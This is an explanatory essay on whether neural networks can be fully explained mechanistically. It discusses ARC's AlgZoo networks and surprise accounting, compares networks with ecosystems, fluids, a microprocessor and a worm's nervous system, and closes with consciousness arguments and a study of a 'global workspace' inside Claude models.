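The error rate follows from geometry. Each pair of numbers is a point in the plane. The researchers draw both numbers from a standard normal distribution, so every direction from the origin is equally likely, and the network's answer depends only on the direction. The answer is wrong inside two thin wedges, between the line where x₀ equals x₁ and the boundary where D is zero. Each wedge has an angle of about 1/4,096 of a radian. Together they cover about 1/2,048 of a radian out of the full 2π, so the predicted error rate is 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000,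 which is very close to the rate the researchers measured. The prediction took a few arithmetic operations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

### Counting surprise in bits

Beating sampling shows that an explanation is useful, but not that it is complete. To measure completeness, the center uses surprise accounting, which measures how much of a network's success still looks like a coincidence given the explanation. An event with probability 1 in 2ⁿ carries *n* bits of surprise, so twenty heads in a row from a fair coin carry 20 bits. If we discover that the coin has heads on both sides, the run of heads is no longer surprising, but having such a coin is somewhat surprising. The total therefore includes the surprise within the explanation plus any that remains in the result.

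The Alignment Research Center counts a network as fully understood when the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it. Choosing the best of 1,024 random networks, for instance, would supply ten bits. Training is a much more efficient search, but it also selects one network from a vast number of possible ones. Some coincidence can remain unexplained, as long as it is no larger than training could have produced.

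For the ten-weight network, the tally is:

| What the researchers checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of α, β, γ and δ is above or below 1 | 4 |
| Which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in the four regions with one active neuron | 4 |
| That a₀ and a₁ agree to one part in 2,048 in the other two regions | 22 |
| Surprise remaining in the accuracy | about 0 |
| Total | about 40 |

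The third row arguably double-counts, because in those four regions the ratio of a₀ to a₁ is α, β, γ or δ, which the row above already compares with 1. An explanation without this repetition would need about 36 bits. Either way, training has to account for the network's success, which would otherwise be a coincidence of around one in a trillion, or somewhat less unlikely than that. The researchers think it plausibly does, because training probably had to push a₀ and a₁ close together to get such a low error rate. They are "relatively comfortable" in saying that they fully understand this network, but they did not measure the amount of optimisation independently, so their conclusion rests partly on judgment.

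It also concerns only one quantity, the network's accuracy. If a network contained a branch like the one in Hilton's example, and one input in a billion triggered it, the branch would change the accuracy by at most a billionth. An explanation of the accuracy could leave the branch out and still pass. The center aims more broadly to estimate any quantity of interest, including the probability that such a branch is triggered, but each new quantity may need more explanation.

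The method used here, going through the regions one at a time, will not work for much deeper networks. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, and a list of checks for all of them would soon take more bits than the weights. Another reader of Gao's post, a mathematician, asked whether there might be a valid explanation for every small region of the data but no global one. ReLU networks already come close to this. Within any one region, the network only multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers and adds the results, so each individual answer has a simple explanation. But we lack a reason why the explanations for all the regions lead to the right answer.

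### Thirty-two parameters and 432

The next network the center analysed takes three numbers as input, has four neurons and 32 parameters, and is right 98.5 percent of the time. An explanation that went through every region would already have been too long, so the researchers looked for approximate symmetries that let them treat several regions together. They produced two estimates of the accuracy, one needing more computation than the other, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. They think they "more-or-less" understand this network fully, but are less sure of this than they are for the smaller one. The analysis also let them build a version by hand that is right 99.99 percent of the time.

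The third network reads ten numbers and has 16 neurons and 432 parameters. It is right 95.3 percent of the time, and nobody at the center can fully explain why. The researchers looked for features here, as they would in a language model, and found some clear ones. Neurons 2 and 4 form a small circuit that depends very little on the others. At each step, neuron 2 takes the sum of the two previous activations, and neuron 4 takes the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum, or zero if it doesn't. With the sequence 3, 8, 5, 9 they behave approximately like this:

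| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 5 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 1 | 9 |

The sum is always the largest number so far. Neuron 7 uses it to compute how far the newest number falls short of the maximum. Neuron 6 does the same but ignores the number just before the newest one, and neuron 1 ignores the number before that. These "leave-one-out" maximums are useful for the task because leaving out the largest number makes the second-largest the maximum.

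The researchers extended the idea by designing a 22-neuron network that computes all ten leave-one-out maximums and is right 99 percent of the time. But the trained network has only 16 neurons, so it cannot be a copy of this design. Most of the 11 neurons outside the known circuit have many strong connections, and the researchers could not match most of the trained neurons to neurons in their own network. Their descriptions of the five neurons in the circuit are also approximations, with larger errors for more complex neurons. They had found a good way to solve the problem and part of how the trained network solves it, but not enough to predict its 95.3 percent accuracy from its weights.

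Two readers of *AlgZoo* then tried. One found a formula that closely matches the signals four of the neurons receive from the rest of the network. It mixes the largest and second-largest numbers so far, in proportions that depend on how long ago the largest appeared, but it does not explain how the network keeps track of where the second-largest number was. The other, Martin Keane, found that switching off almost any neuron badly hurt the accuracy, so the unexplained neurons matter too. Replacing all but the two largest inputs with zeros raised the accuracy to 100 percent. In Keane's account, the hidden state moves along a spiral as the network reads, and the output weights convert its angle into a position. Keane got part of this from watching the network run, and another commenter asked whether it could be deduced from the weights and turned into an estimate of the accuracy. Keane reported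 getting close and posted an analysis that treats the network as a chain of linear steps, but was not sure it was what the center had asked for.

In the talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries* on 31 August 2026, seven months after the release, Hilton (2026) still described such models as "remarkably challenging to fully interpret". Hilton's more modest practical target was an estimate as accurate as one from sampling with the same amount of computation.

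### Larger networks with better explanations

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to explain. The 432-parameter network is difficult to explain, yet researchers have published detailed accounts of much larger ones. In the one-layer network in which Nanda and colleagues discovered the Clock algorithm for modular addition, about 131,000 weights go into and out of the neurons. Addition on a clock face has a great deal of symmetry, and the network's use of circles reflects it, so one formula can describe hundreds of neurons. Finding the second-largest of ten numbers has less symmetry to exploit, and 16 neurons leave little room for a tidy solution.

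Those accounts were also less complete than they first appeared. The Clock algorithm does not describe the Pizza networks, which give the same answers. In 2024 Yip and colleagues argued that even in Pizza networks the neurons were still something of a black box. They proposed that each neuron computes the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, and that the neurons together approximate an integral. Zhong and colleagues had run the network to measure how well their formulas matched its scores. This gives good evidence that a formula is close, but it does not deduce the network's accuracy from its weights.

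Something similar happened with group operations, a family of tasks that includes modular addition and combining two shuffles of five cards into one. Chughtai and colleagues in 2023 and Stander and colleagues in 2024 proposed competing explanations of how small networks learn these tasks, and both papers passed peer review. Wilson Wu, Jason Gross and two colleagues later developed a fuller explanation and turned it into a proof. For 45 percent of the networks they had trained on the five-card task, the proof guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy. They could not get any useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

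This kind of test comes from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Gross, Agrawal and colleagues. If a network has a finite number of possible inputs, anyone can prove how accurate it is by running them all and counting the correct answers. That proof is exact but very long, and it requires no understanding of the network. A shorter proof has to use some fact about how the network works that covers many inputs at once. In the three-neuron network, h₂ − h₃ always equals *b*, so a proof for every pair of numbers takes only a few lines. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on small transformers trained from 151 random starting points to find the largest of several numbers. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful understanding gave tighter guarantees.

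They also ran into an obstacle that matters for larger networks. A trained network's weights differ from any neat description of them in many small ways, with no apparent pattern. A proof has to allow for all these deviations adding up in the same direction. A hundred deviations of size 1 could add up to 100, although with random signs their total would typically be about 10. The guarantee therefore gets weaker as deviations accumulate from one part of the network to the next. A mechanistic estimate avoids this by assuming that the deviations are unrelated unless there is a reason to think otherwise. Because it isn't a proof, the estimate may be wrong.

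### From 432 parameters to billions

The Alignment Research Center points out that large language models can easily do the tasks in *AlgZoo*, and concludes that understanding these small networks fully is "practically a prerequisite" for understanding large ones fully. This seems right about methods, since a method that claims to explain everything a language model can do should be able to explain a network that does one of those things. It is less clear that the language model poses the same difficulty, because it may find the second-largest number in a quite different way. That way may even be easier to understand, since the language model has far more neurons to spare. For example, the network that the researchers built themselves has 22 neurons, compared with 16 in the trained one, and they know what its neurons are for.

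The failures also don't show that no explanation exists. Few people have worked on the 432-parameter network, and their main result so far is a partial explanation that has grown. In *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post outlining plans for the center, the center's new executive director is very confident that explanations exist for networks of any size, but gives less than even odds that finding them is not much harder than training the network. The director sees about a 10 percent chance that the center will reach its most ambitious goals before AI makes the center's work obsolete.

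Large models also pose a difficulty that small ones don't. The inputs in these experiments are random numbers from a known distribution, so the weights are enough to work out the accuracy. A language model's accuracy on geography questions also depends on facts about the world, and reasoning about its weights can't establish which river runs through Vienna. *Returning to ARC* acknowledges this, and its list of what the center would still have to achieve includes separating what a model has learned about the world from how it computes.

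The most definite progress since *AlgZoo* has been on untrained networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied plain stacks of neurons with random weights. They calculated the averages, spreads and correlations of each layer's activations from those of the layer before. For wide networks, this predicted the average output more accurately than sampling did. The method gets worse as networks get deeper, so AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offered $100,000 in prizes in 2026 for better methods on untrained networks, such as ones with eight layers of 256 neurons. For each network of that size, a method could use about as much compute as running the network 32,000 times. Untrained networks have no learned mechanism to discover, so this work tests the calculation methods that an explanation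 of a trained network would need.

In the center's own experiments on trained language models, methods based on the models' internals have not yet beaten the best sampling methods. Hilton described tests on models with one to four layers and roughly a million parameters, where the task was to estimate the probability of outputs rarer than one in 100,000. The best method based on internals did better than plain random sampling, but worse than methods that search for inputs likely to produce the rare output and then correct the estimate for the bias the search introduces. However, the internals-based method used only the last hidden layer, and captured little of the mechanism that a full explanation would have to describe.

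## The comparison with ecosystems and other complex systems

Nobody can yet fully explain a network with 432 parameters, but that may only mean that the methods are young. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, suspect a deeper problem. They regard large neural networks as complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact through many weak, nonlinear connections. Scientists seldom understand such systems by working up from the parts. Meteorologists do not forecast the weather by tracing molecules, and few psychologists try to explain a person's behaviour by measuring what each neuron contributes. The argument runs as follows:

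1. Ecosystems, the weather and brains behave in ways that nobody can usefully derive from their parts.
2. Large neural networks are systems of this kind.
3. Researchers should therefore study large networks at the level of functions and patterns.

The comparison with ecosystems comes from Jacob Steinhardt's essay *complex systems are hard to control*, which lists them beside brains, traffic, financial markets and neural networks. Hendrycks and Hiscott do not mention ecosystems. Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, credits Hendrycks, a former student, with much of the thinking behind the essay.

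Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering instead of studying circuits. Researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons that correlate with a trait such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns, for example with steering vectors. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that single components matter less than their organisation, because models often behave much as before after researchers remove entire layers.

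Both essays rely on the idea of emergence, which has a weaker and a stronger meaning. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) uses the term for properties of many-part systems that we can describe with a theory that has far fewer variables than the detailed mechanism. A weather map, for example, gives the pressure and wind at each place and leaves out the molecules. Steinhardt uses the stronger meaning, that behaviour at one scale cannot easily be reduced to behaviour at smaller scales. The slogan "more is different" comes from the physicist Philip Anderson. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), he doubted that anyone could reconstruct complex systems from the properties of their particles alone. He wanted scientists to look for new laws at the larger scale. But a system can have a simple large-scale description that also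 follows from its parts, so emergence in the weaker sense does not establish the argument's opening claim.

### Sea stars, mussels and wolves

In 1966 the ecologist Robert Paine reported the effects of removing the ochre sea star, which prefers to eat mussels, from a rocky shore. Mussels took over the rock and crowded out weaker competitors such as barnacles, and the number of species occupying the space fell from 18 to nine. Ecologists now use the term keystone predation when a predator makes room for weaker competitors by holding back the strongest one (Gillis, Thomsen and Tonkin, *Keystone Predation*, 2025). "Sea stars keep mussels from taking over" is a functional description because it gives the sea star's role without following individual mussels or explaining how a sea star opens a shell.

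When a disease began killing sea stars along the Pacific coast of North America in 2013, ecologists could use this description to predict how mussels would respond. Heat and drying out set the highest point on the shore at which mussels can live, and sea stars set the lowest, so losing the sea stars should let mussels spread down the shore but not up it. Gerraty, Cox‐Ammann and colleagues (2026), in *Marine heatwave and keystone predator loss drive broad‐scale decline*, compared surveys from before and after the outbreak at 13 sites. Mussel cover had risen by about 7.5 percentage points. The lower edge of the mussel beds had dropped by about 13 centimetres, while the upper edge had not detectably moved. *Keystone interdependence* also describes an increase in mussels after the sea stars collapsed. A marine heatwave struck in the same years, so the disease was not the only change, but the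 mussels did spread down the shore and not up it, as predicted.

Evidence for keystone predation elsewhere is mixed. Gillis and colleagues found almost 2,000 publications that mention it, but only 25 that tested it by changing the number of predators. Ten of these found consistent support, seven found that the effect depended on conditions such as temperature, waves or nutrients, and eight found no support. The prey were mobile in all eight studies that found no support, but also in six of the ten that found consistent support, so mobility alone does not predict when the effect will occur.

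The wolves of Yellowstone National Park are a better-known but less successful example. Wolves, cougars and grizzly bears were missing from the north of the park for most of the twentieth century. Elk ate the willows along the streams, and the tall willows disappeared. After wolves returned in the 1990s, an early study seemed to show that they were helping trees recover by scaring elk away. "Wolves protect the trees" became a famous functional description, which implied that restoring the predators would restore the vegetation.

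In *Does restoring apex predators to food webs restore ecosystems?*, Hobbs, Cooper and colleagues (2024) compared willow plots over 20 years, with and without simulated beaver dams and protection from browsing animals, in every combination. The willows reached the height expected of a restored community only where they had both a dam and protection from browsing. Untreated willows stayed well below that height, both in the experiment and at 21 randomly chosen sites.

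The loss of beavers explains the result. Beavers need tall willows, which grow well in the wet ground around beaver dams. When elk ate the willows, the beavers left, and the streams became narrower, with steeper banks. Reducing the number of elk could not reverse these changes. According to UC Santa Cruz's *What happens to ecosystems when you restore iconic top predators?* (2025), which describes a review of more than 170 studies, bison are another obstacle. They eat the same saplings as elk, but the adults are too large for wolves to kill. Later studies also failed to support early theories about which places frightened elk would avoid.

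Nothing in the description of what wolves do showed that it depended on beavers. Ecologists found that out by varying two parts of the system separately, which is how one looks for a mechanism. They needed to study only species and streams, not molecules or even individual elk.

This weakens the comparison with tracing molecules. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for features and circuits, which they hope will play the part that species play in ecology. They do not follow electrons through a computer chip, and most do not try to explain one weight at a time. Whether large networks contain middle-sized parts such as features and circuits is an open question, but ecology gives no reason to stop looking.

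Hendrycks and Hiscott also object that any explanation short enough for a person to grasp will leave out edge cases, where an AI system's behaviour is most likely to be dangerous. They argue that if a paragraph could capture what a model that takes up terabytes does, a much smaller model should have been enough. This is a serious objection to short mechanistic explanations, but it also applies to functional descriptions, which are short too. The functional description of the wolves, for example, omitted the role of beavers.

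### Deriving the laws of fluids

Weather forecasters rely on equations for the motion of fluids, and they used these equations long before anyone could derive them rigorously from colliding particles. David Hilbert raised the problem of deriving them in 1900, as part of a famous list of open problems. Deng, Hani and Ma (2025), in *Hilbert's sixth problem*, solved it for a thin gas of hard spheres. Yu Deng received a Fields Medal in 2026, partly for this work, which Kenig (2026) describes in *On particles and waves*. In three dimensions, the derivation goes like this:

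1. Start with N identical spheres of diameter ε, which move in straight lines and bounce off one another according to Newton's laws. A full description takes 6N numbers, three for each sphere's position and three for its velocity.
2. Let N grow and ε shrink while Nε² stays equal to a constant α, the collision rate. If α is 1 and ε is 0.001, there are a million spheres, and they fill only about 0.05 percent of a box whose sides have length 1. In the limit, the density *f* of spheres at each position *x* and velocity *v* obeys Boltzmann's equation, (∂ₜ + v·∇ₓ)f = αQ(f). The left-hand side describes how spheres drift, and Q(f) describes how collisions change their velocities.
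3. Let the collision rate α grow. The velocities at each place settle into a bell curve that depends only on the density, average velocity and temperature there. The equations of fluid motion describe how these quantities change.

The description shrinks from 6N numbers to five at each point in space: one for density, three for velocity and one for temperature. This reduction is emergence in Krakauer and colleagues' sense, and it follows from the parts.

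The hard part was showing that spheres about to collide are almost statistically independent. Boltzmann's equation assumes this, because Q(f) uses only the density of single spheres and leaves out correlations between them. Collisions could destroy the independence, since two spheres that have collided may affect each other again later, either directly or through other spheres. In 1975 Oscar Lanford proved that the independence lasts for a short time. Deng and colleagues proved that it lasts as long as Boltzmann's equation has a well-behaved solution, by showing that repeated collisions have a negligible effect on the statistics.

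The result contradicts the idea that large-scale laws can't be derived from small parts. But it supports Hendrycks and Hiscott on a more practical point, because forecasters didn't need the proof and still don't track molecules. Unlike the story about wolves, the proof gives conditions under which the law holds. The gas must be thin, the spheres must start in nearly independent random states, and collisions must be frequent. Knowing these conditions helps people see where to be careful in applying the law.

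A similar derivation probably would not work for a trained network. Its neurons, like the brain cells that Lillicrap and Kording contrasted with atoms, may not be interchangeable. An untrained network is closer to a gas because its weights are random and independent, but training makes the weights depend on one another. Those dependencies are what the network has learned, so a theory that averages them away would leave out what we most want to explain.

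### Whether neuroscientists have given up on parts

Brains might seem the clearest support for studying functions. In The Transmitter's *Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience*, the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell says that tracing which neurons drive which others is too narrow an approach. The same signal can have different effects because the receiving neurons' response depends on the animal's goals, its past and the evolution of its species. He argues that a pattern of activity has its effects because of what it means to the animal.

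The philosopher Aliya Rumana replies that finding the neurons involved is a necessary step but only the first. Brain scans had linked a region at the front of the brain to stopping an action already begun, but this did not explain how the stop signal could overtake the command to act. In 2004 Adam Aron and Russell Poldrack proposed that the stop signal takes a shorter pathway. Researchers used the functional description to decide where to look for a mechanism, and the mechanism then explained how the stop signal could arrive in time.

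Mitchell, too, thinks that neuroscientists can't leave neurons out of an explanation. On this view, what a pattern means depends on which connections respond to it. The two sides disagree about which facts to add to an account of neurons.

### How networks differ from ecosystems

The Stanford linguist Christopher Potts thinks neural networks should be much easier to understand than living things. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), he calls them "closed, deterministic systems that we designed and built ourselves". Biologists don't seem put off by their harder task, so AI researchers should be at least as ambitious. The experiments on shores and willows show how much of a practical advantage researchers have when they study networks instead.

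Researchers can measure a neural network completely, which they can't do with an ecosystem. Gerraty and colleagues estimated mussel cover from what lay under about 1,100 points at each site, whereas a researcher with access to a network can record every activation. Researchers can also repeat an experiment exactly. Nobody can rerun Yellowstone's twentieth century with the beavers left in place, but a network given the same input twice will produce the same scores, apart from small rounding differences on some hardware. (Chatbots often give varied answers because the software around the network picks among likely tokens at random.) Finally, researchers can make almost any intervention in a network. Hobbs and colleagues needed 20 years to vary two factors, while a researcher can silence a neuron, see what changes, restore it and move on to the next one in seconds.

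Ecosystems also change in response to an experiment. Elk may change their habits when wolves arrive, and both populations may grow or shrink. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, although later layers can sometimes compensate for damage to earlier ones. Steinhardt grants that single neurons are not adaptive agents as animals and companies are, but argues that groups of neurons could come to act like agents, and that a model in use is part of a larger system of people and software that does adapt. The adaptation of that larger system is a good reason to study how people use models, but not a reason to think that the network itself can't be explained.

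Potts's description is overstated in one respect, because training set the weights and nobody built the mechanism the way engineers build a bridge. Easy access also doesn't guarantee understanding. A good test of how much access helps would use a system that is just as open to experiment but whose workings are already known.

### A microprocessor with every transistor visible

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip found in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. In a simulation, Jonas and Kording could record the state of every transistor and disable any they chose. They treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours.

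| Method | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Disable one transistor at a time and see whether each game starts | 1,560 transistors stop every game, 200 stop two and 186 stop only one | No transistor is specialised for a game; they make up general parts such as adders |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few respond strongly to particular brightness levels | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting the brightness |
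| Use timing to infer which regions influence which | In *Pitfall*, the registers influence the accumulator, but not the reverse | The influence goes both ways |
| Summarise all the activity as six patterns | Some patterns match the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | Both signals are real, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information |

Computer science students learn a full explanation of this chip. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and uses it to move numbers between small stores called registers or to combine them in an arithmetic unit. That unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. The explanation covers several levels, much as Marr recommended for brains. Jonas and Kording's methods did not recover it, even though the chip was deterministic and they could measure all of it and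 change any part.

The microprocessor study is strong evidence that full access to a system is not enough to understand it. But it does not show that the system lacks a mechanistic explanation, because the chip has an unusually good one. The study also weakens the argument that a system's robustness to damage is a sign of emergence. Disabling any one of about 45 percent of the transistors made no difference to whether the games started, but that is no reason to stop explaining the chip through its parts. Removing a whole layer from a language model is more drastic, but robustness to that should be interpreted with the same caution.

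The result only partly carries over to neural networks. Jonas and Kording simulated only the first ten seconds of each game and could not choose what the chip computed. They thought their results would have meant more if they could have isolated one operation. Interpretability researchers often can, as Kantamneni and Tegmark did with addition. On the other hand, people designed the chip in tidy modules. Training does not favor such modules, so a network's parts may be much harder to separate.

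### A worm with 302 neurons

Sceptics also often cite the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. In 1986, White and colleagues published its wiring, the first complete set of connections for any animal's nervous system (Emmons, 2015, *The beginning of connectomics*). Forty years later, *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (Sar, Patton and colleagues, 2026) still describes the exact relationship between the worm's wiring, its neural activity and its behaviour as unresolved.

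The difficulty of explaining the worm's 302 neurons is less discouraging for work on networks with billions than it looks, because the worm's wiring diagram leaves out much of the mechanism. Experiments have not settled which of its synapses excite the next neuron and which inhibit it. Modellers commonly assume that 26 of the neurons inhibit others and that the rest excite them. *Systematic generation of biophysically detailed models with generalization capability for non-spiking neurons* reports that researchers lack the electrical details of most of the neurons, so many models give every neuron the same properties.

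The three-neuron network that finds the larger of two numbers shows how much the signs of connections matter. Given 7 and 2, it outputs 7. Someone who knew the strength of every connection but assumed they were all positive would calculate activations of 9, 2 and 2 and an output of 13, and would not discover that the network computes a maximum. An artificial network's weight file contains the sign and strength of every connection.

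Even an incomplete map has been useful. Sar and colleagues built a simulation from the worm's wiring, stimulated its neurons one at a time and grouped those that responded alike. The neurons for crawling forwards and backwards fell largely into separate groups, while those for sensing chemicals and touch were spread across several. This functional description is derived from the parts, although it depends on the simulation's assumptions.

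### The version that survives

The strong version of the argument holds that large-scale behaviour in complex systems has no useful explanation in terms of parts. The fluid equations and the microprocessor both count against it. A reader of Steinhardt's essay objected that "complex systems are hard to control" is partly circular if "complex" just means hard to understand. Defining complexity by something else, such as a large number of nonlinear interactions, avoids the circularity, but then the microprocessor is complex too, and engineers understand it. Ruling out an explanation in advance would require a different kind of argument, for example that some computations have no shortcut (computational irreducibility).

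A more modest version of this claim holds up well. Researchers who can see and change every part may still learn very little if they don't know which larger units to look for. A description of functions can guide them, or be useful by itself, before anyone knows the mechanism. Jonas and Kording say that the most obvious help would have been better theories, because if they had known that the chip contained adders, they could have searched for one. This is a reason to start with functions, but not to stop there. The prediction about mussels needed no deeper account, but the one about willows failed because of a dependence that researchers could find only by looking more closely at the parts.

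Hendrycks and Hiscott's practical advice is also more moderate than their title. They would reduce spending on mechanistic interpretability without ending it, partly because of the analogy and partly because, in their view, more than a decade of work has produced almost no returns. Potts disagrees, citing examples such as induction heads, whose discovery led to better designs for other kinds of language model. But Potts concedes that interpretability has not come close to making AI safer, and says that someone whose livelihood depended on judging a model's risks should, for now, rely mainly on teams trying to make the model misbehave.

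## The comparison with consciousness

People who doubt that large networks can be fully understood also compare them with consciousness. Neuroscientists have studied brains for over a century, but nobody can explain how brain activity gives rise to experience. The comparison mixes three separate arguments: that a complete account of a mechanism may still leave experience unexplained, that some things may lie beyond human understanding, and that consciousness scientists make progress with theories of function without a full account of the neurons.

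### What a complete mechanism might leave out

In 1995 Chalmers divided the problems of consciousness into easy ones and a hard one. The easy problems include how a brain tells stimuli apart, focuses attention, reports on its own states and controls behaviour. Many of them are unsolved, but we know that solving one means finding the mechanism responsible. The hard problem is why any of this comes with experience. The philosopher Joseph Levine had earlier called this an explanatory gap. Once we know how heated water molecules escape into the air, nothing about boiling remains puzzling. A similar account of pain would cover which nerves fire and how they make someone shout and pull a hand away, but we could still ask why it hurts.

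Predicting and explaining what a system does are among the easy problems, even when the behaviour is talk about experience. Suppose a chatbot writes that it is in pain. A mechanistic explanation would trace those words back through the layers to the prompt and the weights. It could explain everything about the chatbot's behaviour and still not settle whether the chatbot feels anything.

Chalmers's argument assumes that behaviour has a mechanistic explanation. He asks us to imagine a zombie, a physical duplicate of a person that does everything the person does, for the same physical reasons, but has no experience. If we can coherently imagine this, an account of the person's behaviour need not mention experience. Some philosophers reply that experience causes part of what people do, so a purely physical account of human behaviour would be incomplete. It is hard to see how such an account of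 a neural network would be incomplete, because the weights and the input determine every score by arithmetic that anyone can rerun.

### Concepts that people cannot form

A monkey will never understand electrons, however long it studies them, because it can't form the concept. In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn argued that people are in the same position with respect to consciousness, and called this cognitive closure. His argument goes roughly like this:

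1. Some natural property of the brain explains how it produces experience.
2. We can't discover this property by introspection, which acquaints us with our experiences but not with our brains.
3. We can't discover it by studying brains either. What we observe there is matter arranged in space, and explaining those observations never requires a concept that would connect matter with experience.
4. We have no other way to form the concept, so the explanation exists but is closed to us.

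The third step is doubtful, since physicists have formed concepts such as quantum spin that resemble nothing anyone has observed. But even if McGinn is right, a single missing idea prevents people from understanding consciousness, whereas no step in a neural network requires an idea that people lack. Someone who has followed the three-neuron network that finds a maximum already understands multiplication, addition and ReLU. Most of what a large model does consists of such operations, but nobody has a way to organise trillions of them.

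Anyone who applies closure to networks therefore also has to argue that too much detail can prevent understanding as thoroughly as a missing concept can. Detail seems easier to deal with, because people can divide it among themselves, write it down and give it to computers, while adding more people doesn't help if no human can form the concept. Whether an explanation too large for any one person still counts as understanding is a separate question.

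A network with features that match no human concept would be a closer parallel. But researchers could still describe such a feature by the inputs that activate it and its effects on later layers, and they might learn a new concept by doing so. If the description were too long to follow, the obstacle would again be the amount of detail.

### How scientists study consciousness anyway

Most consciousness scientists set both arguments aside and ask a narrower question about how information we are aware of differs from information the brain processes without our noticing. One influential answer is global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars put forward in 1988. It holds that the brain has many specialised processors for vision, language, movement and so on, which work in parallel and largely in isolation. Information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that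 broadcasts it to all of them. We can then talk about it, remember it and reason with it.

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers recognise when information enters the workspace. About a quarter of a second after someone is shown an image, activity either surges and spreads across many brain areas, which is called ignition, or dies away. An image at the threshold of visibility can produce either outcome on different trials. The workspace also has limited capacity, which explains why people absorbed in a task can fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit.

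Researchers found these signs without tracing every neuron, which supports using functional theories to make progress but not stopping at them. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, with Jean-Pierre Changeux, went on to propose a mechanism, a network of neurons with long fibres that is densest in areas such as the prefrontal cortex. Neuroscientists also work with incomplete accounts of neurons partly because they have no choice. Dehaene and Naccache call replacing one conscious thought with another, and watching what changes, a dream for their field, and researchers have now done something similar in a language model.

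### Looking for a workspace in a language model

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues tested ideas from global workspace theory on the internals of Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. The usual evidence that a person is conscious of something is that they can report it. The researchers therefore looked for representations that a model could put into words, whether or not it was about to.

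Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures how a small change to the residual stream at one layer affects the residual stream at the end of the network, at the same token and at later ones. For layer ℓ they compute

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where *h* is the residual stream, *t* is the position of the change and *t′* is the same position or a later one. The average covers 1,000 passages of text. Multiplying a layer's activations by J_ℓ, and then by the matrix the model uses to score tokens, gives a ranked list of words. If nudging the activations in some direction tends to make "spider" more likely, now or later, the lens labels that direction "spider". The averaging matters because in any one passage almost anything might lead to "spider". A quiz could make it the answer to a question about Tuesday.

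Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for what a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, can represent together. They tested whether it has five functions associated with conscious access. In most of the tests, they replaced one word's direction in the activations with another's.

| Function | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The model thinks of a sport; researchers swap "soccer" for "rugby" | It names rugby |
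| Control | The model works out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting | "Nine" and then "seven" appear in the J-space, but not in the output |
| Reasoning | Asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has; researchers swap "spider" for "ant" | The answer changes from 8 to 6 |
| Flexible use | One swap, "France" for "China", in several different questions | The capital becomes Beijing, the language Chinese and the continent Asia |
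| Selectivity | The model reads a Spanish passage; researchers swap "Spanish" for "French" | Asked for an author who wrote in the language, it names Victor Hugo, but it continues the passage in Spanish |

These are clear-cut examples, but the swaps often failed. In Sonnet 4.5, the swap produced the intended answer 70 percent of the time on 50 questions with an unspoken middle step, like the one about the spider. In the wider test of flexible use, it worked in 76 of 192 trials, most reliably for countries and poorly for number words.

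Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representation of a concept in two. The J-space part accounted for only 6 or 7 percent of the representation's variance. Yet swapping that part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped everything else.

The same information can also be inside or outside the J-space, depending on the task. A model that continues a text with lines of equal length has to track how many characters it has used. No numbers appeared in the J-space while the model did this, and swapping numbers there did not affect where it broke the line. When the model was asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and a swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. Removing the ten strongest J-space directions at every token, over a wide range of layers, reduced the model's accuracy on multi-step questions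 almost to zero, but it could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions.

Dehaene and Naccache had asked for a test of ignition. Gurnee and colleagues fed the model blends of two country names. In early layers the activations shifted gradually as the blend changed, but starting a little over a third of the way through the network, they jumped from one country to the other at a threshold.

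### How much of the theory the tests support

All this describes function, with unusually good causal evidence, but is still some way from explaining the mechanism. The experiments show that a later part of the model uses "ant" to produce 6, but not how. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, points out in the same collection of commentaries that the J-lens identifies a model's variables but reveals little about its algorithms. Gurnee and colleagues don't know what causes a representation to enter the J-space. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" also can't show how the model relates them, which is the problem Chalmers raised about a network in which "kill" and "humans" are both active. Some lists make no sense to the researchers. These could be noise, concepts with no one-word name, or content that people are failing to recognise. Only the last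 would resemble cognitive closure, and nobody has shown that it happens.

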